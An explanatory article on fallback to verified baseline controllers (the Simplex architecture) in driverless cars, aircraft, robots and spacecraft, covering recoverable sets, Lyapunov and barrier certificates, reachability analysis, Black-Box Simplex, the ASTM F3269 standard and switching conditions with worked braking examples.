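# Fallback to verified baseline controllers in autonomous vehicles, robots and spacecraft

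## What a fallback controller is and what it is made of

A fallback controller is a simple control program that takes over a machine when the main program is about to steer it into danger. Engineers build fallbacks into driverless cars, aircraft, drones, robots and spacecraft because the main program is often too complicated to prove safe, especially if it contains a neural network. The fallback has a much smaller job, so engineers can still rigorously verify it.

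A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a lorry standing in its lane. The neural network that plans the car's path has misclassified the lorry as a sign above the road, so it plans to drive straight on. A second program can only brake in a straight line, and it needs 40 metres to stop the car at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A third program reads the distance to the lorry from radar ten times a second, and each time calculates whether the car could still stop if braking began at the next check. The car covers 2 metres between checks. At 43 metres from the lorry, the network keeps control because the car will still have 41 metres at the next check. At 41 metres, waiting for the next check would leave only 39, so the third program transfers control from the network to the braking program, and the car stops a metre short of the lorry.

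Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) name these parts in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. The network is the **advanced controller**, which runs the machine under normal conditions and is designed for performance, such as manoeuvrability, fuel economy or a short journey. The braking program is the **baseline controller**, which is certified in advance for one task, keeping the machine inside a region of safe operation. The program that reads the radar is the **decision module**. It is also certified, and it transfers command to the baseline controller when the machine could leave the safe region before the next check. The design that joins the three is called the **Simplex architecture**.

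### Why engineers divide the work

The braking program can't drive the car to a destination, but engineers can check it because it does only one thing. They have to establish that the brakes stop the car within a known distance on a known surface, which they can do with arithmetic and a test track. To check the neural network, they would have to establish that its plan is safe in every scene its cameras might record.

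Testing alone will not close that gap where the required standard is high. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites the threshold in commercial aviation, where a failure is "extremely improbable" if its probability is one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

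A fallback lets engineers base a safety proof on the safety mechanism instead of the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety mechanism is usually easier to verify than a high-performance controller, because the proof can ignore every goal except staying safe. The proof does not get harder as the advanced controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. For a company that retrains its driving network every few weeks, not having to repeat the proof may be the greater advantage. Hobbs and colleagues add that the advanced controller should deserve some confidence even without the safety mechanism. If the fallback had to take over at every junction, the car would make little progress, and each takeover would rely on the proof's assumptions holding on that stretch of road.

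*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on those of the computer scientist Lui Sha, illustrates the same division with a classroom exercise. A student must write a program that sorts a list. He knows bubble sort, which is slow, by heart, but has only a 50% chance of writing quicksort, which is fast, correctly. A correct fast program earns an A, a correct slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If he hands in quicksort alone, he fails half the time. If his program runs quicksort, checks the result and falls back on bubble sort when the result is wrong, it always sorts the list correctly, and half the time it does so with quicksort alone.

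The decision module in a physical machine has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent a failure, because damage such as a car's collision with a lorry cannot be undone. A sorting program, by contrast, can sort the list again after a bad first attempt.

### From factory upgrades to an argument about simplicity

The Simplex architecture began as an answer to the fear of updating factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify that code had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars.

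The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that the copies share every design error, so voting cannot catch these errors. Voting also creates what they call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

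Under analytic redundancy, two controllers may behave quite differently as long as both satisfy the same set of requirements. Similarly, airline passengers would not choose an oxygen mask over a pressurised cabin, but either keeps them alive. New software first runs alongside the old version, and the system monitors the new software's output without acting on it. Once that output has settled, the new software takes command, and it loses command if it breaks the requirements.

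Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged on a cart that falls over unless the cart keeps moving to balance it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran and add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Three years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a chemical vapour deposition system, a standard type of equipment in semiconductor manufacturing. Later prototypes included a controller for the F-16 fighter.

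The pendulum result covered only errors in the application software. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, notes that the early prototype could not have kept the rod upright with a faulty sensor. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, extended the design to handle a class of physical failures as well as software failures.

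Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, turned the engineering practice into a general argument. His target was the common belief that diversity makes software robust: have several teams write the same program independently, let the programs vote, and their different mistakes will cancel out. The Illinois slides set out his reasoning from three premises. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits these premises gives the probability that a program runs without failure for a time *t*:

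*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

*C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. If three teams split one budget equally, each gets a third of the effort, which triples the exponent. If a single team with the whole budget would reach a reliability of 0.90, each of the three teams would reach only 0.73. A two-out-of-three vote among their programs would have a reliability of 0.82, which is still lower than the single team's.

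That result depends on the starting figure. Diversity wins if the single team could reach more than about 0.96. At 0.99, for example, the vote would come to 0.997. But this calculation assumes that the three programs fail independently, and there is evidence that they don't. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that programs written by different people to the same specification sometimes contained the same mistake, and that later experiments replicated the finding. Sha's case against diversity is therefore strongest when it includes both points, that splitting the budget weakens every version and that the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

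Simplicity changes a different term in the formula, complexity. On the same assumptions, a baseline controller with a tenth of the complexity, built with a third of the effort, has a reliability of 0.97. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the decision module, which must also work. But they show why Sha preferred to put effort into one small program that has to be right and accept a large one that is merely good.

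### The return of the idea with learned controllers

Phan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that unverified techniques such as machine learning made this kind of protection more important. The case is stronger now that engineers put foundation models into vehicles and drones. These are very large neural networks trained on broad data, and formal verification does not scale to them. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) base their proposal for such machines on the Simplex architecture. They separate the learned controller's capability from its authority over the physical machine, which lasts only while a monitor can confirm that the conditions for safe operation hold. When it cannot, authority passes to a controller that gives up performance for predictability, for example by braking in an emergency, putting a drone into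 a hover or abort mode, or driving at restricted speed.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of the complete design. The design is valuable because engineers can make safety claims about the whole machine without first showing that its learned network is correct.

This approach is a form of **runtime assurance**, which keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening, instead of proving the main controller safe beforehand. The Simplex architecture intervenes by replacing the advanced controller altogether. Other designs leave it in command and use a safety filter, a component that adjusts the controller's output just enough to stay safe. The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues count the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as runtime assurance, with the pilot as the unverified controller.

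### Safe now and safe later

The decision module must switch to the baseline controller before a safety limit is broken, so engineers distinguish two sets of states. A state is a full description of the machine at one instant, including, for example, its position and speed. The **safe set** contains all states in which no safety limit is broken. The **recoverable set** contains the states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine inside the safe set from then on.

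Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in the safe set. To stop in time it would have to brake at more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity, so it is not in the recoverable set. (Their own vocabulary differs: they call the first set the constraint set and keep "safe set" for the second. Anyone who compares papers in this field has to check which is meant.)

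The recoverable set depends on the baseline controller and on the conditions its designers assumed. The car in the opening example needed 40 metres to stop on a dry road. On an icy road, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it would need 100. A decision module that still used the dry-road figure would switch to the braking program 60 metres too late, and the car would hit the lorry even though the program behaved as its designers had proved it would.

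Safety can also depend on quantities other than position and speed, such as battery charge. Phan and colleagues study a small ground rover that must never run out of power. Its safe set is every state with some charge left in the battery, and its recoverable set is every state with enough charge to get back to the last power station it visited. The baseline controller for this purpose turns the rover round and drives it back to that station. The designers derive the decision module's battery threshold from a navigation guarantee that the trip back will use no more energy than the trip out did.

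### When switching off is not an option

Some machines need no baseline controller because cutting the power makes them harmless. Sha and colleagues call a system **fail-safe** if a fault leaves it in a harmless state. In their 1995 design, the safety controller was an optional part intended for equipment that is not fail-safe. An inverted pendulum on a cart is not fail-safe, because the rod falls if the motor stops working. A system is **fail-operational** if it can keep performing a reduced function after a fault.

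The reduced function a fallback must provide depends on where the machine can safely end up. Hobbs and colleagues observe that ground vehicles, and aircraft that take off vertically, can come to rest. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may have to fly a holding circle, and a spacecraft may need an orbit that stays clear of other objects. A driverless car can stop, but on a motorway it needs working brakes and steering for several more seconds to do so.

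The table gives a typical arrangement for four kinds of machine.

| Machine | Advanced controller | Baseline controller | Decision module | Where the fallback leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Learned planner that chooses path and speed | Controller that brakes and steers to a stop | Check that the car can still stop in the space ahead | Standstill in a stable place, the "minimal risk condition" |
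| Fighter aircraft | Pilot or learned autopilot | Automatic roll to wings level, then a pull-up | Prediction of whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground | Continued flight, away from the ground |
| Industrial robot | Learned motion planner for the arm | Controlled stop of all joints | Monitor of the arm's speed and its distance from people | Standstill |
| Spacecraft | Software that carries out the planned mission | Basic control of power, temperature and pointing | Fault protection, the onboard monitors that detect failures | "Safe mode", in which the craft waits for commands from the ground |

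All four machines have a minimum function that is much simpler than the full one. According to Crenshaw, the architecture is useless for a problem that cannot be divided into a minimal set of features and a desired set. This division can also disappear mid-journey. When an airliner is nearly out of fuel, its minimum function changes from flying in a holding circle to landing, which requires a controller that is much harder to verify.

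## How the baseline controller is proved safe

To prove a baseline controller safe, engineers look for a set of states that the machine never leaves while that controller is running. For the car in the opening example, finding this set took one line of arithmetic, because the stopping distance determines the states from which the car can still brake in time. An aircraft or a power network has no such simple formula, so engineers have to find the set by other means.

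### The recoverable set in one dimension

The difficulty already appears in a machine whose state is a single number *x*. Like an inverted pendulum, this machine drifts away from zero faster the further out it is:

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

Here *x*′ is the change in *x* per second, and the actuator can set the control *u* anywhere between −1 and 1. The safe set contains every state in which |*x*|, the distance from zero, is at most 2.

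At *x* = 1.5, *x* grows by 0.5 per second even under the strongest possible correction, *u* = −1. The drift strengthens as *x* grows but the correction cannot, so *x* passes 2 after 0.7 seconds. From *x* = 1.01, *x* takes 4.6 seconds to pass 2 under the same correction, but no controller can prevent it. All states with |*x*| between 1 and 2 are therefore safe now but will become unsafe under any controller. A baseline controller that can use the full correction has a recoverable set from −1 to 1, half as wide as the safe set. One that uses only half the correction has a recoverable set from −0.5 to 0.5.

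In general, if *S* is the safe set, the recoverable set *R* is

*R* = {*x* : φ(*t*, *x*, *d*) ∈ *S* for every *t* ≥ 0 and every allowed *d*}

where φ(*t*, *x*, *d*) is the machine's state *t* seconds after the baseline controller takes over in state *x*, and *d* stands for disturbances such as wind. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, set no time limit in their definition, because engineers generally cannot say in advance how long the baseline will need to overcome the machine's momentum. The state 1.01 illustrates the danger of a limit: a check that looked four seconds ahead would pass it.

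Engineers rarely compute *R* exactly, and they don't have to. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, accept any set that contains no unsafe state and that the machine cannot leave under the baseline controller. If the set is smaller than *R*, the machine is still safe but performs worse, because the decision module takes control away from the advanced controller in some states where it doesn't need to.

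A recoverable set that is too large is dangerous, and the obvious way to make this mistake is to use the safe set itself. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a study of learned controllers in mobile phone networks, calls this "a common error in applied runtime assurance" but doesn't count how often engineers make it. Al-Eryani also points out that the two sets sometimes coincide, which may help explain the error. If the actuator in the example could reach *u* = −2, it could hold the machine at *x* = 2, and every safe state would be recoverable.

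### Lyapunov functions

The oldest way to certify a recoverable set uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number *V* to every state. *V* is zero where the machine should come to rest and positive everywhere else. While the baseline is in control, *V* decreases until the machine reaches that rest state, so a machine that starts with *V* below a given threshold stays below it. If all states below that threshold are safe, they are also recoverable.

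For a linear machine, a computer can find such a function directly. The state is now a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart and the angle and turning rate of the rod it balances.

1. Engineers write the machine as *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* and the baseline controller as *u* = *Kx*, where *A*, *B* and *K* are matrices. Under the baseline the machine then follows *x*′ = (*A* + *BK*)*x*.
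2. They choose the form *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where the matrix *P* is still unknown. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions.
3. *V* falls along every path if the matrix (*A* + *BK*)ᵀ*P* + *P*(*A* + *BK*) is negative definite, which is the matrix equivalent of being below zero.
4. Each safety limit has the form *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ 1, for example a maximum angle of the rod. The ellipsoid respects that limit if *a*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*a* ≤ 1. The limits of the actuator lead to similar conditions.
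5. After a change of variables, all these conditions become linear matrix inequalities, which standard solvers handle quickly. The solver returns the largest ellipsoid that satisfies them, and it can choose *K* at the same time.

The engineers therefore supply a linear model and a list of limits, and they get a baseline controller and a region in which it is safe. Once they have *P*, the decision module can check with only a few multiplications whether a state is inside the ellipsoid.

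The certified region is often much smaller than it could be. In the one-number example, the ellipsoid is an interval. With the baseline *u* = −2*x*, the machine follows *x*′ = −*x* and returns to zero as long as |*x*| starts at no more than 0.5. Beyond that, the formula gives a command outside the actuator's limits of −1 and 1, so the certificate covers only states from −0.5 to 0.5. In reality the actuator would stay at its limit, and the machine would still recover from any state closer to zero than 1.

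An ellipsoid also leaves out some of the space within the safety limits, because those limits usually form a box and an ellipsoid cannot fill the corners. The largest ellipsoid inside a box covers 79% of it with two variables, 31% with four, and 0.25% with ten.

The method also has a more basic restriction: it applies only to linear machines. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write that there is no direct way to create a trusted baseline and decision module when the dynamics or limits are nonlinear. They say this has limited the use of the Simplex architecture.

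### Barrier certificates

A **barrier certificate** works for many nonlinear machines, and it does not require the machine to settle at a point of rest. It is a function *B* of the state that meets three conditions while the baseline is in command:

- *B* is positive in every unsafe state.
- *B* is zero or negative in every state from which the machine may start.
- *B* never increases as the machine moves, whatever the disturbances do within their allowed range.

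A machine that starts with *B* at or below zero can never reach an unsafe state, because *B* would have to rise above zero for it to get there. The surface where *B* equals zero is the barrier, and the states where *B* is at or below zero are recoverable.

In the one-number example, *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 is such a barrier for the controller *u* = −2*x* with its output capped at −1 and 1. The rate of change of *B* is 2*x*(*x* + *u*), which is zero or negative for every |*x*| up to 1. This certificate covers the whole recoverable set, twice the width that the Lyapunov calculation found for the same controller. (Here it is enough to check the third condition behind the barrier. Yang and colleagues impose it in every state of an operating mode, which is stricter but makes the search for *B* easier.)

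Yang and colleagues apply the method to **hybrid systems**, machines that jump between modes with different equations, as a water tank does when its pump starts. They add the condition that a jump must not carry the machine across the barrier. Their tank has three modes and one variable, the water level, which rises and falls in a cycle. Because the level never settles, a Lyapunov proof that it comes to rest is impossible, but a barrier proof only has to show that it stays within its limits. Their other example, a car that has to obey a stop sign, has three modes and two variables.

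To find *B*, the computer represents it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares can't be negative. A solver therefore searches for coefficients that turn every condition into a sum of squares. It needs the machine's equations and limits as polynomials, along with the allowed range of disturbances. Yang and colleagues' solver sometimes returns wrong answers because of numerical errors, so they pass each result to Z3, a separate program that searches for any state that violates one of the conditions. The largest application they cite is an industrial system with ten variables.

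Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use the certificate to decide when to switch controllers as well as to prove the baseline safe. Their design, Barrier-based Simplex, automatically derives the switching condition from a Taylor expansion of *B*, which estimates *B* a short time ahead from its current value and rates of change. The decision module then only has to evaluate a formula. They tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural network as the advanced controller. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and they report that the switching conditions were not overly cautious.

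### Reachability analysis

With reachability analysis, engineers calculate where the machine can go instead of searching for a function that confines it. They supply a model of the machine under its baseline controller, a set of starting states and a range of disturbances. A program advances the whole set by a short time step, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box, and repeats. If a new shape lies entirely inside the earlier ones, the program has reached a fixpoint, which means the machine cannot reach any new states and the result holds for all future time. If none of the shapes contains an unsafe state, together they form a certified part of the recoverable set.

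Suppose the one-number machine starts with its state anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, under the capped controller. Half a second later, its state must be between −0.84 and 0.84. That interval lies inside the first one, so the program reaches a fixpoint after one step.

Real programs have to round outwards to be sure of missing nothing. If the program enlarged its result by 10%, the new interval would extend to 0.92 and no longer fit inside the first, so the check would fail although the controller is safe. Yang and colleagues say this happens often in practice, because the excess accumulates with every step and often prevents a fixpoint. The number of regions to explore also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and an expert may need many attempts to tune the program. Maderbacher and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach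 a given state. When a program fails to certify a controller, engineers may therefore not know whether the controller is unsafe or the analysis was too coarse.

Most of these difficulties arise because the result must hold forever. Over a few hundredths of a second, errors have little time to build up, and an onboard computer can do the calculation while the machine moves. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines this short-term calculation with offline analysis. For an inverted pendulum whose motor has limited force, the combination more than doubled the region that the earlier approach could certify. The calculation also ran on ARM processors and small Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which was the first time this kind of analysis had been run for a hybrid system in real time on embedded hardware.

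Yang and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They compute a barrier certificate in advance to establish which states are recoverable for all time, and use reachability only to check where the advanced controller could take the machine before the decision module runs again.

| Method | What engineers supply | What they get | Systems it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function with linear matrix inequalities | Linear model, linear limits | An ellipsoid of recoverable states, and the baseline controller if they want one | Linear machines, with fast computation |
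| Barrier certificate | Polynomial model, unsafe and starting states, range of disturbances | A function whose zero level encloses recoverable states | Polynomial machines, including those with several modes; Yang and colleagues cite one with 10 variables |
| Reachability analysis, offline | Model, starting states, range of disturbances | A region that is safe for all time, or no answer | Nonlinear and hybrid machines with few variables |
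| Reachability analysis, in real time | The same model, with the current state and command | All states that the machine can reach in the next moment | Larger machines over short times; Yang and colleagues cite one with 30 variables |

### Checking a backup plan at run time

These methods need a baseline controller that is simple enough to analyse. Some controllers that work well in practice are not, such as neural networks and model-predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. In the **Black-Box Simplex** architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, the baseline controller needs no advance proof and may even be wrong, because the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it. At every step, the system does the following:

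1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller takes that command as the start of a longer sequence, which ends with a command that the machine can repeat for ever. A car's sequence might steer it to the side of the road and stop it there.
3. The decision module works out what the whole sequence would do. It simulates the machine if the model is exact, and uses reachability analysis if there is uncertainty.
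4. If the sequence keeps the machine safe for all future time, the decision module stores it and carries out the first command, which is the advanced controller's.
5. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the decision module discards it and carries out the next command in the sequence it stored earlier.

The machine starts with a stored safe sequence, such as remaining parked. Only another safe sequence can replace it, so the machine always has one, however badly the two controllers behave. The proof therefore requires trust only in the decision module and the model it uses.

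This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new sequence and so kept the machine parked forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second property, transparency. The advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a safe sequence available, the baseline always finds such a sequence, and the decision module always accepts it.

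In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots that start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and must cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers used model-predictive control, and the researchers made them unreliable by cutting their calculations short. In one run with seven robots, the baseline produced a plan at step 11 that would have sent two robots across each other's path. The decision module rejected it, and the stored sequence kept all seven apart. In another run with twelve robots, the decision module fell back on its stored sequence ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

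That run was more successful than most. When Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the twelve-robot test 20 times, on average only 8% of the robots reached their targets or came near them. With thirteen or more robots, none did. The robots were safe, but they kept retreating from the circle and turning back towards their targets.

This happened because a conflict between two robots sent all of them back to the stored sequence. Sheikhi and colleagues changed the decision module to return robots to the stored sequence one at a time until the combined plan is safe. Success rose to 99% with twelve robots and 94% with thirteen, but fell to 59% with sixteen. The safety proof covers both versions, so it doesn't show whether the robots will complete their task.

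The other test used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle, where they would collide. The baseline controller came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original lookup table took hundreds of gigabytes, so engineers had compressed it into neural networks, with some loss of accuracy. Most analysis of ACAS Xu had involved only two aircraft.

With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, within the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With seven aircraft, the closest approach was 277 feet under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions at each of three required distances. With fifteen aircraft, a system of 240 variables, the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex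 was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the aircraft stayed closer to their intended routes when Black-Box Simplex supervised the networks, because it kept them 1,600 feet apart rather than 5,342.

These methods work in flight only if the calculation finishes in time. For seven robots with small errors in their sensors or movements, reachability analysis took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would run at less than four times real time. The controllers choose a new strategy every two seconds, so a computer running at that speed could look only about seven seconds ahead before each decision. A real formation of fifteen aircraft would need faster code or several processors.

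### Proofs on demand

Maderbacher and colleagues still require a verified baseline but postpone most of the verification. Before the machine starts, they prove the baseline safe in a small region. When the advanced controller would take the machine outside that region, the system tries to prove the baseline safe in the new states. If the proof succeeds, the system adds those states to the region permanently; otherwise, the baseline takes over. Black-Box Simplex, in contrast, checks a new plan at every step and does not store where earlier plans were safe.

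In one demonstration, a number must stay between −3 and 8. The initial proof covers −1 to 2. The advanced controller, which maximizes the number, outputs a command that would move it to 4. Reachability analysis shows that the baseline would bring the number back down from there, so the region covered by the proof expands up to 4.

The next request is for 6, and this time the proof fails because of a gap in the baseline's rules, which let the number keep rising once it is above 5. To repair the baseline, the system searches through short sequences of commands. It finds that two "down" commands in a row lead back to 4, where the baseline is known to be safe, and adds them to the rules. After one more repair, the region extends to 8, the edge of the safe set.

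Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on models of two Formula 1 tracks, Spielberg and Silverstone. The baseline steers the car to the middle of the track, turns it parallel to the road and stops it. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. After that, each on-demand proof took less than a second, and a simple test of whether to switch to the baseline took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many proofs, but the number settled at about 40 per lap. If a computer is too slow to finish a proof while the machine is moving, the baseline can take over, and the computer can complete the proof later and use the result the next time.

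Engineers can choose how large an area around the new state each proof should cover. In a test of 15,000 control cycles, the smallest setting led to 2,945 successful extensions, and the baseline took over 123 times. The largest setting led to only 803, but the baseline took over 268 times because proofs for larger areas failed more often. Repairs are much slower than proofs. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours of computing for the Spielberg track and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing repairs in a simulator before the machine goes into service.

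### What "verified" leaves out

All of these proofs hold for a real machine only as far as their equations describe it. In the racing model, the car can change its speed instantly. A real car needs room to brake, so a certificate based on an instant stop would not hold for it. ACAS Xu contains a similar simplification. Its commands are meant to turn an aircraft at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, but an F-16 has to roll before its heading begins to change. Sheikhi and colleagues list this among their reasons for not trusting its networks as a baseline.

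The one-number machine's recoverable set extended to 1 on either side of zero. The table gives the new limit when just one such assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | What is really the case | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | The drift is 25% stronger | 0.80 |
| Disturbances | An outside force pushes with a strength of up to 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Actuator health | The actuator delivers half its rated output | 0.50 |
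| Sensor accuracy | The reading of *x* may be wrong by 0.1 | 0.90, as measured |
| Timing | The baseline takes over 50 milliseconds late, while the advanced controller pushes outwards | 0.90 |

The errors also add up. With the stronger drift, the outside force and the weak actuator together, the limit would be 0.16. A decision module that still used the limit from the original proof would let the machine go six times as far.

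A barrier certificate already covers a stated range of disturbances. Widening that range makes the recoverable set smaller, but the guarantee then holds under larger disturbances. Hardware failures are harder to include in the proof, and Yang and colleagues assume that the hardware is reliable. Sensors matter because the decision module compares a measured state with the certified set. According to Al-Eryani, published guarantees assume that any error in the measured state is either zero or random with known statistics.

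The proof also covers the control law as written on paper, not the program that runs on the machine. A programmer can make a mistake when coding the law, and even a correct program can miss its deadline. Mehmood and colleagues warn that an unverified controller might enter an endless loop or crash an operating system it shares with the trusted parts. They suggest setting time limits, with a default command if no answer arrives in time, and running the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

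Maderbacher and colleagues observe that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume without proof that the baseline is verified and the switch is correct. They write that the architecture loses its safety guarantees without that verification.

### What the aviation standard requires

Regulators need a rule for how much evidence is enough, which a proof about equations cannot provide. The international standards organisation ASTM provides a framework for aircraft, chiefly unmanned ones, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21). ASTM first issued the standard in 2017 and lists this 2021 edition as active.

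F3269 calls the advanced controller the "complex function" and the baseline controller the "recovery function". It divides the decision module into a safety monitor, which selects the controller, and a switch, which carries out the selection. It adds an input manager, which checks data before the other trusted parts use them. A person may act as either controller.

The input manager, safety monitor, switch and recovery function must all be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that their developers worked with an acceptable level of rigour, as determined by a safety assessment of the aircraft. This definition does not require a mathematical proof, so a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate would be one piece of evidence among others. The complex function need not be assured. Its makers can use commercial software without access to the source code, or upgrade the function after the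 aircraft's initial certification with few changes to the approval.

ASTM also separates the safety limits from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing a limit counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, so designers must derive from each limit a threshold that triggers earlier. They also have to establish the system's "coverage", the operating conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, a recovery function that works only above a certain altitude gives no coverage below it.

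The standard addresses some of what a proof about equations leaves out. The input manager compares independent measurements with known models of behaviour. It might reject an altitude reading that rises while other instruments show a descent. The standard also covers the order and timing of events, and an appendix gives an example timing requirement. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which developers have to address separately.

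## When to switch to the baseline and when to switch back

The baseline controller can keep the machine safe only if it takes over while the machine is in a recoverable state. The decision module therefore needs a rule that transfers control in time but doesn't interrupt the advanced controller needlessly. For now, we assume that the decision module has exact information about the machine's state.

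### The switching condition

The **switching condition** is the test that decides when the baseline takes over. The decision module runs at fixed intervals, and between two checks the advanced controller can do anything the actuators allow. The baseline must therefore take over if the advanced controller could move the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check. If *R* is the recoverable set, Δ is the time between checks, and Reach(*x*, Δ) contains every state the machine could get to from state *x* within that time, the decision module switches when

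Reach(*x*, Δ) ⊄ *R*

that is, when at least one of those states lies outside *R*.

This rule keeps the machine safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state. If the condition is false at one check, the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next, whatever the advanced controller does. If the condition is then true, the baseline can take over from that recoverable state. Engineers need to know the range of commands the advanced controller can give, but not how it chooses them.

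In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues list three ways to test whether the machine could leave the recoverable set before the next check. The method that needs the least computation is to shrink the set in advance by the furthest the state can move between checks, and to switch to the baseline whenever the state is outside the smaller set. The decision module can also simulate the machine up to the next check or, if the model is uncertain, calculate every state the machine could reach by then.

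A simulation can use the command that the advanced controller has just proposed instead of the worst command it could give. In this method, which Hobbs and colleagues call a probe step, the decision module accepts the command only if the next state would be recoverable. This leads to fewer takeovers because the module no longer guards against commands that the advanced controller has not proposed.

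### A braking example

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its baseline controller brakes at a verified 6 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 18.75 metres. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in the meantime. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the car holds its speed during that delay. The decision module has to allow for three distances:

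1. Before the next check, the car could travel 1.51 metres and speed up to 15.2 metres per second.
2. While the brakes respond, it would travel another 3.04 metres.
3. Braking from 15.2 metres per second would take 15.2² / (2 × 6) = 19.25 metres.

The baseline therefore has to take over once the obstacle is less than 23.8 metres away, which is about 5 metres more than the braking distance alone. With a probe step, the trigger distance depends on the proposed command. If the advanced controller is already braking at 3 metres per second squared and proposes to continue, the decision module can wait until the obstacle is 22.4 metres away.

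If a slippery road limits deceleration to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car still has 19.25 metres left when the brakes begin to work, but it now needs 33 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 9.8 metres per second (35 km/h).

### The price of a margin

Engineers could prevent that collision by calculating the trigger distance for a slippery road, which gives 37.6 metres. But this margin would cause needless interventions on a dry road. Suppose the advanced controller has seen the obstacle and plans to brake fairly firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, starting 30 metres away and stopping 2 metres short. The slippery-road rule would switch to the baseline before the advanced controller had begun to brake, while the dry-road rule would let it finish the stop.

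Checking less often also increases the margin. If the decision module in the example ran every half second instead of every tenth of a second, the trigger distance on a dry road would rise from 23.8 to 32.3 metres. A stronger baseline reduces the margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses a baseline designed to move each robot towards safer states as quickly as possible, so that the advanced controller can keep control for longer.

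Hobbs and colleagues call a system nuisance-free if it leaves the main controller as much room as feasible and interferes only when necessary. They suggest comparing designs by how long the fallback is in control, how much it changes the commands, how close to the limit it acts, and how large a region it leaves to the main controller. These measures matter because a car whose fallback took over at 37.6 metres on every road would pass any test based only on collisions.

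### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

A hard switch replaces the whole command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, repeated jumps between two controllers can wear out actuators and interrupt other onboard equipment. Passengers may also dislike the jumps, for example in a car that can intervene only by braking as hard as possible. A safety filter avoids them because it only adjusts the command.

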